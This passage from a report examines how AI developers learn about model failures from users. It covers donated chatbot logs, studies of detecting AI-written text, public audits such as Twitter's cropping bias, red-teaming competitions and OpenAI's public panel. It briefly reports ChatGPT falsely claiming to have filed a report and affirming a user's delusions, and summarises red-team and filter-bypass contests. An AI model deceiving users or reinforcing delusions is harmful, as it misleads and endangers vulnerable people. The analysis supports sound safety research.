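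These precautions make failures that depend on length harder for others to study. Moore's team could check 20-message extracts by hand for identifying details, but found reliable checks of the longer versions infeasible and did not release them. Other developers can therefore see the short test but not the longer conversations in which models did worse.

People who have recovered can explain what a transcript leaves out, such as why they believed the chatbot, what was happening at home and what finally made them stop. The Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, has helped researchers reach them. It gave Moore and colleagues logs with the owners' consent, after removing identifiers. The researchers also interviewed many of the same people, and their accounts were consistent with their logs. This consistency is reassuring because someone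 who has been ill, talked to reporters or filed a lawsuit may remember events differently. However, these accounts don't include people who have not recovered.

Going over the episode can hurt them again. Lines needed six months before he could review his logs. He had gone back to ChatGPT within days of nearly dying, and Ars Technica reports that he alleges it tried to draw him back in. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks told another news outlet he came out worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Interviewers should therefore not ask people to reread their transcripts or return to the chatbot. Someone else can read the log first, as Adler did, and ask only about what it doesn't explain.

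Combining donated logs with interviews after recovery seems clearly better than recruiting vulnerable people as testers. Researchers can see from the logs what the model did without relying on the user's judgement at the time, then interview the user once that judgement has returned. A company can't use either method to detect a new failure before it has hurt someone, so they work best as a source of tests for the next model.

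### Whom OpenAI consulted

OpenAI relied mainly on clinicians. By October 2025 its Global Physician Network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, and more than 170 of them had worked on its mental health research in the preceding months. They wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of models' answers and advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from old and new models. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

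This work led OpenAI to make the Model Spec more explicit that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress, and should respect users' relationships with other people. Brooks's experience would have justified both changes. The clinicians did not always agree, though. Two of them agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if they had tossed coins.

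The company also set up an advisory council. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) explains that the council would help define well-being and set priorities, while the physicians provided specialist medical knowledge. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six members, of whom five are researchers in fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction and one is a former paediatrician who had run a health foundation. The members advise OpenAI, which makes the decisions. Their comments influenced the wording of the alerts sent to parents when a teenager seems to be in distress.

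None of OpenAI's announcements describes a role for people who had been through a delusional episode with ChatGPT. The announcements mention user research and data from real conversations, so these people's messages may have informed the work without giving them any say in it. OpenAI may also have interviewed some of them privately. But it named its experts and described their tasks in detail, and it would have had little reason to leave these people out if they had a similar role.

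Clinicians were the right people to ask how to reply safely to a delusional person, but they were less likely to learn two things Brooks knew: ChatGPT had claimed to have filed a report, and the support team had answered an account of psychological harm with advice about nicknames. Fixing these problems requires no medical training. Adler suggests giving the model an accurate list of its features, testing whether it describes them honestly and staffing support properly.

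Affected users eventually contributed to *DelusionEval*, a test that OpenAI helped fund through its grant programme on mental health and AI. In its acknowledgements, *DelusionEval* thanks Brooks and the Human Line Project for putting the researchers in touch with participants. The code is public, so OpenAI can run the short version on its next model if it gets access to the conversations.

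## Experiments comparing experienced and inexperienced users

Nobody has a full list of a model's faults, so nobody can count how many users miss or imagine when they complain about it. Researchers can count both kinds of mistake in an experiment if they know the right answers in advance. The most detailed experiment of this kind tests whether people can tell if an article was written by a person or a language model, which is a narrower skill than finding faults.

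### Recognising AI-written articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and the other half were counterparts written by a language model with the same titles and subtitles. The readers labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph. They never learned which answers were wrong.

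GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four readers who did not use language models for writing identified 56.7 percent of the AI articles and mistook 52.5 percent of the human ones for AI, so they were close to guessing. Five readers who often used language models for writing identified 92.7 percent of the AI articles and mistook 3.3 percent of the human ones for AI. Average confidence was 4.03 in the first group and 4.39 in the second, so asking readers how sure they were would not have separated the two groups.

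The inexperienced readers treated any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced ones looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but people make more mistakes. They even took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which is a poor rule for journalism.

The experienced readers did not all rely on the same clues. Vocabulary came up in 53.1 percent of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9 percent, but one reader concentrated on whether quotations sounded natural. Only one reader noticed that the models used certain names often, although 63.3 percent of GPT-4o's articles included someone named Emily or Sarah.

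This variety probably helped them as a group. The five then judged four more batches, and their majority vote was right on 299 of the 300 articles. If five people each catch 92.7 percent of AI-generated articles and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will catch about 99.7 percent. Voting helps much less when people are nearly guessing. A majority of five readers like those in the inexperienced group, also making independent mistakes, would catch about 62 percent of AI-generated articles and wrongly flag about 55 percent of human-written ones.

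### New models and disguised text

The later batches were meant to be harder to detect. In one, GPT-4o paraphrased its articles sentence by sentence. Another used o1-pro, a reasoning model that came out during the study. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experienced readers to list the clues they used to spot AI writing, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would escape detection by anyone following it. The table gives the percentage of AI articles caught by the majority vote, by the reader who did worst on that batch, and by the commercial detection program GPTZero.

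| Source of the AI articles | Majority of five | Weakest reader | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 86.7 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 80.0 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 | 86.7 | 100 |
| o1-pro | 96.7 | 16.7 | 76.7 |
| o1-pro, told to evade | 100 | 0 | 46.7 |

The majority never labelled a human-written article as AI-generated, though with 150 human articles the true error rate could be as high as about 2 percent. Another commercial program, Pangram, detected as many AI articles as the majority and wrongly labelled 2.7 percent of the human ones as AI-generated.

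The same reader did worst on both o1-pro batches. This person used ChatGPT every day and had caught 93.3 percent of the paraphrased articles, but had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro often used both. The other four readers each caught at least 86.7 percent of the AI articles in both batches. Experience with older models can therefore mislead someone about a new one, and a company that relied on a single expert might have chosen this reader.

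Giving GPT-4o the guidebook was a poor substitute for using the human readers who wrote it. GPT-4o caught 78 percent of the AI articles across the five batches when given the guidebook and asked to explain its verdicts, compared with 71.3 percent when simply asked for a verdict, but it also mislabelled more human articles as AI. It caught only one of the 30 articles designed to evade the guidebook. The human readers caught most of these, partly because they noticed new oddities, such as too many people with titles like "Dr." and "Prof." Like the graphics workers in UTOPIA, they seem to have known more than they could write down in advance.

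### Who the experienced readers were

Russell and colleagues chose the experienced readers partly by their scores. Only one of the five people in a pilot did well, and that person edited AI-generated text every day. The researchers then recruited ten more people who often used language models, had edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. Five of the ten passed a short test of articles that most of the pilot group had got wrong, and four of those five then scored at least 90 percent on the first batch.

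The 92.7 percent therefore comes from people who had to do well on that batch to be included. The later batches don't have this problem because the group was already fixed. But six of the ten candidates with the right experience did not qualify, so the study shows how good some experienced users can be but is much weaker evidence of how good they usually are.

The two groups overlapped in how often they used language models. Three of the five experienced readers used them weekly, while one of the four inexperienced readers used them daily but worked in finance and operations. The other three inexperienced readers had all worked with text, one as a copywriter and author, but had used AI little or not at all. For these four people, neither heavy use nor a writing background was enough on its own. Perhaps both are necessary, but testing this would require comparing many skilled editors who use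 AI heavily with equally skilled editors who don't.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. How often participants used AI made no detectable difference to their accuracy in telling them apart. This result is compatible with the smaller study, because the passages were only about 100 words long and participants were asked about their AI use in general, not specifically for writing. The participants' average age was 24, and most were university-educated.

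Immediate feedback improved accuracy. Participants who learned after each pair whether they were right got 65.1 percent correct, compared with 55.4 percent for those who found out only at the end. The second group did worse than chance on the answers they were most certain about. Everyday chatbot use provides a lot of exposure but often no such feedback. A programmer finds out when code fails to run, but someone who accepts a plausible summary may never learn what it left out.

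### From recognising style to judging behaviour

Recognising a model's style is similar to noticing that it has changed. An editor who knows that GPT-4o overuses "testament" is well placed to notice when it stops, so it is more plausible that GPT-4o's regular users could detect a change in its tone.

Even this study is an imperfect match, because its readers had to tell AI writing from human writing, not one version of a model from the next. Four of the five experienced readers had never used Claude, and three of those four identified at least 96.7 percent of its articles as AI-written, more than the one reader who had used it. They had apparently learned a style that many models share. Someone could know that style well and still miss a small difference between two versions of Claude.

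The experiment is much weaker evidence that heavy users can judge whether a model behaves well. The researchers knew who had written each article, but they did not study whether the articles were accurate, and readers did not seem to rely much on accuracy as a clue. An editor might immediately recognise an AI-written summary of a court case without knowing that it misstates the law. For a question such as whether a model should comment on the ethics of selling tobacco, there is no established correct answer against which to check users' judgements.

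Directly teaching people about a model's errors has had mixed results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), lessons on how a model tends to fail made users better at predicting its mistakes in ten subjects and worse in four. A user who correctly learns that a model is bad at one kind of question may apply the lesson to questions where it doesn't hold.

### Whether people improve with practice

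Two 2026 studies of chat logs suggest that people settle into habits early and change little afterwards. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who appeared to be new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They deliberately included many frequent users, and used a language model to label the purpose of each of 812,650 conversations and whether the user's task was completed.

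People who used Copilot on 26 or more days wrote longer sentences, did more professional work and completed more tasks than people who used it on ten days or fewer. For requests to summarise something, their completion rate was 19.3 percentage points higher. But heavy users already differed from light users in their earliest conversations. Over time, individuals' messages became only 6 to 10 percent more complex, and their completion rates rose by at most 2 percent. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes.

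Users also tried roughly 10 to 30 percent fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. Heavy users may therefore cover fewer kinds than one would expect from their number of conversations.

The completion measure is weak. The labelling model's labels matched those of two human annotators on only 52 and 39 percent of a test sample, though the researchers estimate that agreement would be 72 and 81 percent across ordinary conversations. The model often marked a task as incomplete when the user had no clear task and had only typed something like "Hi". The measure may therefore mostly reflect how concretely people state what they want. It doesn't show whether they can spot a wrong answer. Some people could also have improved while others got worse, leaving the average unchanged.

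The second study, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), analysed users' wording in 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users of a free public chatbot site. The researchers took the first message of each conversation and separated the request from the phrasing around it, such as "can you" or "please". According to the curves they fitted for regular users, by the twentieth conversation a person had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of phrasing. Most of these phrasings appeared within the first five conversations, and users did not converge on a shared expert style.

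Users may keep a phrasing because it works and still get better at checking the answers or at choosing what to delegate, so this is weak evidence that they stop learning. Zhu and colleagues studied only opening messages, so they could not see how people reacted to a bad reply.

Their data include one sign that habits can loosen. When 246 people who had been using GPT-3.5 moved to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. These people had chosen to switch, so this doesn't show that they would have noticed an unannounced change of model. But it suggests that a company should watch how experienced users behave just after a release, when they are trying things they had stopped trying.

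Anthropic's (2026) *Economic Index report* on Claude use that February gives some evidence that users learn with experience. Conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points for users doing the same kind of task, and 4 points after also adjusting for things like the model and country. Anthropic thinks people may learn by doing, but acknowledges that early adopters may always have been different and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

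The Copilot logs are better evidence on this question because they track the same people over time. They show that a gap between light and heavy users can exist with very little learning. But they cover only six months of one product in 2024, so they don't rule out slower improvement or more learning with today's agents.

If most of the difference between experienced and inexperienced users is there from the start, a company could identify promising testers from their first few conversations without waiting a year. But it couldn't expect randomly chosen people to become equally good testers by using its model every day.

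### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have given novices, heavy users and professional testers the same model and counted the failures each group found. The closest is a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in which red-teamers and ordinary field testers tried the same three AI applications. The red-teamers tried to make each application break its rules, while the field testers used it to plan a trip, plan a meal or read about a television series without spoilers.

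NIST combined annotators' judgements and testers' questionnaires into a risk score out of 10, where higher means riskier. Red-teaming scored higher than field testing for the travel application (2.88 against 2.36) and the meal planner (3.39 against 2.80), but field testing scored higher for the television application (4.29 against 3.55). The television result came from the field testers' own opinions. On annotators' labels, red-teaming scored slightly higher for all three applications.

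These figures compare two kinds of testing, not two levels of experience. The groups had opposite instructions and answered different questionnaires, so a higher score doesn't mean one group was better at finding faults. Ben Vanik's analysis of Claude Code can't show the effect of experience either, because it came from one person who was both a heavy user and a skilled programmer.

Researchers could compare heavy and light users directly by planting known faults in a model, such as forgetting earlier instructions or praising bad work. They could recruit people with and without professional testing experience for both groups, then record who noticed each fault and who explained it correctly. Some participants in every group should get the model without the planted faults, because people who are told to look for problems will usually report some.

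## User audits and public red-teaming

Users of Twitter, now X, noticed in 2020 that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces. Researchers have since cited the episode as evidence that ordinary users find faults experts miss, and companies have tried to organise such searches through bounties, audit websites and public competitions. Most participants have been students and hackers, so the results are only indirect evidence about heavy long-term users.

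### Twitter's image cropping

When a photo was too large for a preview, a Twitter model scored each part of it by how likely people were to look there, and Twitter cropped the preview around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, and the preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin. Swapping the two sides of the picture did not change whom the preview showed.

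*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how thousands of other users joined in. One user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that his red tie was the reason, so a tester swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

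Twitter had checked the model for bias before introducing it. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* says the company tested pairs of faces from different groups, and calls the failure to publish the method an oversight. Engadget reports that Twitter at first said its investigations had shown no racial or gender bias.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) contradicted this with a larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. For each comparison between groups, they joined 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photos and recorded which face the model selected. *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people, men* (Dave, 2021) reports overall differences from equal treatment of 8 percent in favour of women and 4 percent in favour of white people. The largest gap was between white women and Black men, where the model selected the woman 63.5 percent of the time.

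The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but their examples couldn't have established it. A 4-point difference means the model chose the white face in about 54 of every 100 mixed pairs, so anyone could have found plenty of examples of either preference. A tester would need roughly 1,200 different pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias that small. One user ran a systematic test with 92 pairs and found a preference for Black faces, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about 10 points in each direction.

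That user's photos also had white backgrounds, while most of the celebrity photos had dark ones. Yee and colleagues suspect that high contrast raised the model's scores, which could explain why the preference changed direction, but they call this speculative. When they scored each photo separately instead of joining the pairs, the preference for white men over Black men reversed.

A different complaint, first made in January 2019, was that the model cropped out women's heads and showed their chests. Few people joined that investigation. Yee and colleagues later tested 100 photos of each sex, chosen to make a bad crop more likely, and found that the crop missed the head in no more than three per sex. In those cases, the model had usually selected something like the number on a sports shirt. The bad crop that users had noticed was real, but the test did not support their theory that the model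 focused on women's bodies as a leering man would. Yee and colleagues still thought that such a crop could demean a woman, whatever its cause.

Twitter could address the problem without first settling its cause. In May 2021 it began showing standard-sized photos uncropped in its mobile timeline, according to a company post republished by Predictive Analytics World. The change gave people more control over their own pictures, with little downside for other users. Few disputes about a chatbot's behaviour can be resolved this easily.

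### The bias bounty

Twitter's investigation of its image-cropping algorithm took eight months. In Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021), Kyra Yee calls the investigation "pretty limited in scope" and wishes the community had a formal way to report concerns her team had not thought of.

Twitter then offered a bounty for finding bias in its cropping model. Software companies have long used bounties to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Twitter gave entrants the model and its code and asked them to design their own assessments. The contest opened on 30 July 2021, lasted little more than a week and paid $7,000 in prizes, according to Tech Brew (2021).

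The entries found biases well beyond the two categories that Twitter had tested. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reports that the winning entry showed the model preferred slim, young faces with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features. The second-placed entry found a bias against people with white or grey hair, and the third found that the model favoured English text over Arabic.

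The bounty is stronger evidence for opening a system to outsiders than for consulting its users. Entrants had access to the model and needed the skill to run experiments on it, which most of the people who complained in 2020 did not have. By then, Twitter had also begun to abandon automatic cropping, so there was little left to fix.

### Do users find what experts overlook?

Shen and colleagues argue that everyday users are good at finding harmful behaviour that formal audits may miss, even when those users know little about the technology. The main reasons they give are that some faults appear only in real use and that a team may lack the background to recognise a harm or know where to look. In their best example, a product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

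The paper supports its claim with 15 cases. The researchers began with prominent ones they already knew and found others by searching news and social media. This method is reasonable for studying how such audits develop, but not for measuring how often they succeed, because failed complaints rarely make the news. Nobody counted the faults that experts found but users missed.

In nine of the 15 cases, the everyday user who started the audit was also a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur. Joy Buolamwini, for instance, was a computer scientist when she noticed, as a user, that face-analysis software did not detect her face. She then measured the fault with formal methods. Her case supports the claim that personal experience helps people know where to look, but it does not show that expertise is unnecessary.

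Two of the cases show that the attention users' claims receive has little to do with whether the claims are accurate. Small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They posted evidence for years and filed almost 700 lawsuits, but every lawsuit failed and nobody proved the bias. Guests on Booking.com noticed that a hotel given the lowest mark on every question still scored 2.5 out of 10. They were right, but their finding got little attention outside the site. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1.

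The business owners most resemble heavy long-term users. Their income depended on Yelp and they checked their pages constantly, so they were alert to missing reviews and had a strong reason to suspect the company, much as Claude Code's users suspected Anthropic of saving money.

Later papers tend to repeat the claim with more confidence than the evidence allows. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes research into why users are "so effective", which takes their effectiveness for granted. A 2026 paper on AI-assisted auditing calls it a "finding" that regular users uncover failures experts overlook. The cases show that this sometimes happens. To show that users are better than experts at finding a particular kind of fault, researchers would have to have both groups test the same system. The experiments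 on experienced users also lack this comparison.

### WeAudit

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a website they built to guide people through an audit of an image generator. The user types a prompt and inspects the pictures. The site can show the results of two prompts, such as "photo of professor" and "teaching assistant", side by side, and keeps a history of earlier attempts. Users who are stuck can look at worked examples from expert audits or see which subjects other people have neglected.

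A user who finds something harmful fills in a form describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Engineers may never build the suggested fix, but it often clarifies the complaint. The report then goes to a forum, where other people discuss it and check whether it is clear and reasonable. Their comments may lead the user to try new prompts.

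In the main study, 45 students at an American university used the site to audit Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. They worked alone for 40 minutes and could then use the forum for three weeks. They filed 164 reports, and 74 percent of these compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until seeing them beside much better pictures of "Indian people". Only 17 students commented in the forum.

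The students mostly looked for familiar problems. Race accounted for 37 percent of the labels they used for affected groups, and gender for 32 percent. Those who opened more worked examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried, but many of these reports were close variations on the examples. The students may therefore have partly learned from the site to find what experts already knew. The paper credits them with discovering previously undetected biases, but no experts audited the same model for comparison.

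Ten people who evaluate generative AI at companies then reviewed the reports. They liked the explanations of who might be harmed and thought these would be more useful than simple ratings. Several said that forum comments expressing surprise would help them decide what to fix first, and one said these comments predicted which problems would attract media attention. That is useful to a company, but the problems that attract attention may not be the most harmful. None of the reviewers was responsible for the audited model, so they were imagining how they would use the reports. The study records no fixes.

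The reports were also difficult to check. Deng and colleagues recruited 84 online workers to review them, and on average about 80 percent of the workers said they could understand why the person who wrote a report found the output harmful. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm but most of the workers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people in groups with few members among the workers. If so, a company that filtered reports by majority vote could throw out the very reports it had invited users to write.

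### AI assistance for auditors

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) adapts WeAudit's steps for HAAC, a system in which AI helps people test a chatbot that recommends products. One AI agent suggests messages to try, another reads the conversation and flags possible failures, and a third drafts the report. The human decides what to send, whether the chatbot failed and what to submit.

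The auditors were 71 students on one course, most of whom had never done red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes with the AI agents and 12 minutes without them, in an order that varied between students. On average, 4.0 percent of a student's attempts succeeded without the agents and 14.2 percent succeeded with them. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way.

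The auditors decided what counted as a success, which makes the increase hard to interpret. The AI agents may have helped them find more failures, or may have persuaded them to call more answers failures. With the agents, they rated 43 percent of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14 percent without them. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from.

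Students submitted 150 of the 160 reports the AI drafted without changing a word. When the AI flagged a failure, the type of failure in the student's final record matched the AI's label 96 percent of the time. However, students did not accept all its judgements. The AI flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, but students counted only 51 of the 310 as successful attacks. The study covered one short session, so it can't show whether people defer more to the AI as they get used to it.

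Students also tried more kinds of approach with the AI's suggestions than without them, and 24 said the AI had helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined. Six said it had narrowed their thinking, including one who began writing messages in the AI's style. This narrowing is a particular problem if a company wants users for what they know from their own lives, because a heavy user with an AI assistant might write a longer and clearer report that contains less of their own experience.

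### DEF CON and later competitions

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies break their rules. Park and colleagues describe the participants as hackers, students and researchers. In their report, the organisers counted 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations with eight models, on 21 topics ranging from security to misinformation and human rights. Participants succeeded in about 2,700 conversations, or 15 percent.

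Participants averaged 1.2 successes each, but the average doesn't show whether most people found something or a few found nearly everything. There also seems to be no public list of what the companies fixed afterwards. Each session lasted 50 minutes, so nobody could have discovered a failure that takes weeks of conversation to develop.

In a much larger competition in spring 2025, the security startup Gray Swan worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to test 22 AI agents in 44 realistic situations. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000, about 3 percent, made an agent break a rule, for example by giving someone unauthorised access to data. The organisers turned a selection of the successful attacks into a benchmark for testing other models. The benchmark is a more lasting result than a list of winners, but it does not show that any company has fixed a particular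 fault.

In another contest, held in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past a filter designed to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Only four of them passed all eight levels, and only one of those four used a single method that worked on every level. Anthropic introduced filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 that May, but it is hard to tell how much the contest influenced them.

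If four people out of 339 can find what everyone else misses, the main reason to attract a crowd may be to find those four. That reasoning doesn't apply to harms such as insulting stereotypes, because a company also needs to know how different people see them. A skilled attacker who can prove that a filter fails still can't say whether people in another country would find a picture degrading.

Hackers and students are also a different group from long-term users. A competitor tries to produce a forbidden answer and knows immediately whether it worked, while most heavy users come across failures by accident. Some competitors surely use chatbots heavily, but the published figures do not separate them from people who had barely used one. These events are good evidence that outsiders can find security failures, but they provide almost no evidence about whether heavy users are better at recognising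 sycophancy, a change in tone or a decline in quality.

### Why professional red teams rarely meet users

Professional red teams could make up for this by studying how people use a product. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, and found that few of them used any research on users. The work often took place just before a finished product went on sale, when there was little time to ask how people would use it or to change the design.

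Narrow assignments also kept the teams away from users. One interviewee oversaw a system that wrote comments on social media posts. Its four team members each monitored a list of keywords and discussed only those. Another interviewee said managers had ordered the red team to stop its attacks because the managers wanted the defending team to win. When the researchers asked whom the work was meant to protect, interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers, including teenagers, people who are easily misled and "only consumers".

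One company put what it called "high-quality users" on its red team, but it chose them as potential attackers and assigned them to cause disruption. It used their persistence and did not ask what had gone wrong for them in ordinary use. Companies could do both, as long as they didn't mistake this kind of red-teaming for learning about users' ordinary problems.

The interviews were done in one country, mostly with young men, more than half of whom had under a year's experience, so the findings may not apply to the largest American laboratories. Deng and colleagues found some of the same difficulties when they interviewed seven people at companies that already paid outsiders to test their AI. Five said that users' different life experiences were a key reason to involve them, but that their teams struggled to draw on those experiences.

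Developers can also try to simulate users. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model write attacks in the voice of invented people, such as a yoga instructor. They acknowledge that these characters only approximate real perspectives.

### What outside finders need

People who find a fault need somewhere to report it. Twitter's users made their case in public because they had no formal channel. When Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI about psychological harm, he got advice about nicknames. A public thread lets other people test the claim, but it favours faults that are easy to show in a picture. A fault that takes a month of private conversation to appear needs a confidential channel and someone with time to read the evidence.

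The evidence also has to be reproducible. The four company practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what the auditors had tested and how they had found each fault, in addition to the number of failures. One asked whether she could replay the sequence that had exposed a fault after fixing it. Testers of a chatbot therefore need to save the whole conversation and the model's version, then run the test several times, because the same message can produce different answers. Long-term users have an advantage if they keep their chat history, but sharing it raises the same privacy problems as donating logs to researchers.

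Pay for user auditors is hard to design. Students using WeAudit tried about five sets of prompts for every report they filed, and some who filed few reports wrote ones that the practitioners found especially valuable. Paying for each report would reward quick, obvious findings, while paying by the hour would attract people who only pretend to search. One practitioner suggested a bonus for subjects that nobody had covered. A contest with prizes costs the company less because most participants are paid nothing. All but a handful of the 339 people who tried to get past Anthropic's filter were unpaid.

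Searching for harmful material can harm the people who do it. Park and colleagues note that auditors may have to invent disturbing situations as well as read the answers. Members of a group are often best placed to recognise an insult to it, but they may also find it the most painful to read. Deng and colleagues used students for their first study partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an unfinished system, but this meant the study could not include many of the people whose views such audits are supposed to gather. Companies could let people choose which subjects they test, warn them about what a report contains and pay for support afterwards.

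Testers need legal protection because a company's terms of use may forbid tests that reveal faults, and anyone who runs them risks a lawsuit or a closed account. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Deng and colleagues want policymakers to extend this protection to ordinary users as well as outside experts. It may matter most to heavy users, because a ban could take away years of saved work or a tool they need for their job.

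In March 2025 more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. They wanted a standard form that records the system's version, what happened and which policy the behaviour seems to violate. They asked companies to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and to protect the people who send them. They also proposed a shared centre to pass reports on to every company affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

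Companies have adopted some elements of public red-teaming. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. OpenAI opened a public safety bounty in March 2026 that covers problems such as an outsider taking control of someone's AI agent but excludes most ordinary ways of getting a model to say something forbidden. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for methods that reliably defeat its filters against dangerous weapons.

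These programmes suit skilled attackers much better than long-term users. A company can fairly easily set a price for reports of a broken filter, because it can check the claim and knows what it wants to prevent. None of the three programmes seems designed for someone who reports that a model has become more flattering since March, or that it stops challenging a delusion after several hundred messages. OpenAI could pay for such reports if they included a saved conversation and identified a breach of its Model Spec, but a bounty would not suit objections to the Model Spec itself.

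## Public panels on model behaviour at OpenAI and Anthropic

The people who entered Twitter's bias bounty or posted under #keep4o were self-selected. Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 instead each recruited about 1,000 people from a wider population and asked them how a model should behave. Neither company sought heavy users, so the two studies are mainly useful as a comparison. They show what a company can learn from people with no particular attachment to its product, and what such people are unlikely to notice.

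### How OpenAI ran its study

OpenAI uses the term "collective alignment" for its research into how the public wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which the company said did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller study.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI chose prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree and generated four answers to each. Three answers reflected different opinions about how best to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants each ranked the four answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, explained their rankings, rated criteria for a good answer and wrote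 some of their own. They did not have to read the Model Spec.

To compare these preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave its text to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers according to that text. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

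OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, inferring from one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read every response if the panel grows much larger.

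### What 80 percent agreement means

The 80 percent figure probably refers to pairs of answers. Four answers make six pairs, so the ranker would have put just under five pairs, on average, in the same order as the participant. A random ranking would match three on average.

OpenAI doesn't report how often participants agreed with one another, which makes the 80 percent figure hard to judge. If any two participants agreed on 75 percent of pairs, and every pair was equally controversial, a ranker that always chose the majority's preference would match an individual about 85 percent of the time, so 80 percent would be close to the best possible result. If participants agreed on 95 percent of pairs, 80 percent would mean that the Model Spec often contradicted a clear consensus.

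OpenAI deliberately picked subjective prompts, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests. It would also be higher if one of the four answers were obviously bad.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, which OpenAI concedes probably influenced its rankings. The model may sometimes have favoured answers people like, regardless of the Model Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank answers without the Model Spec, or with some of its rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80 percent, the figure would be very weak evidence about the Model Spec.

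### What OpenAI accepted, deferred and refused

OpenAI divided the proposals into changes of principle and clarifications, where participants wanted something the Model Spec already intended but expressed badly. Staff then reviewed the proposals, and were less likely to change a rule the more authority it had in the Model Spec.

One accepted proposal changed the rule on political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, with the same exception, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. It is clearer than the old rule but not much more permissive.

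Many participants favoured letting the model tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it intended to allow this, but deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

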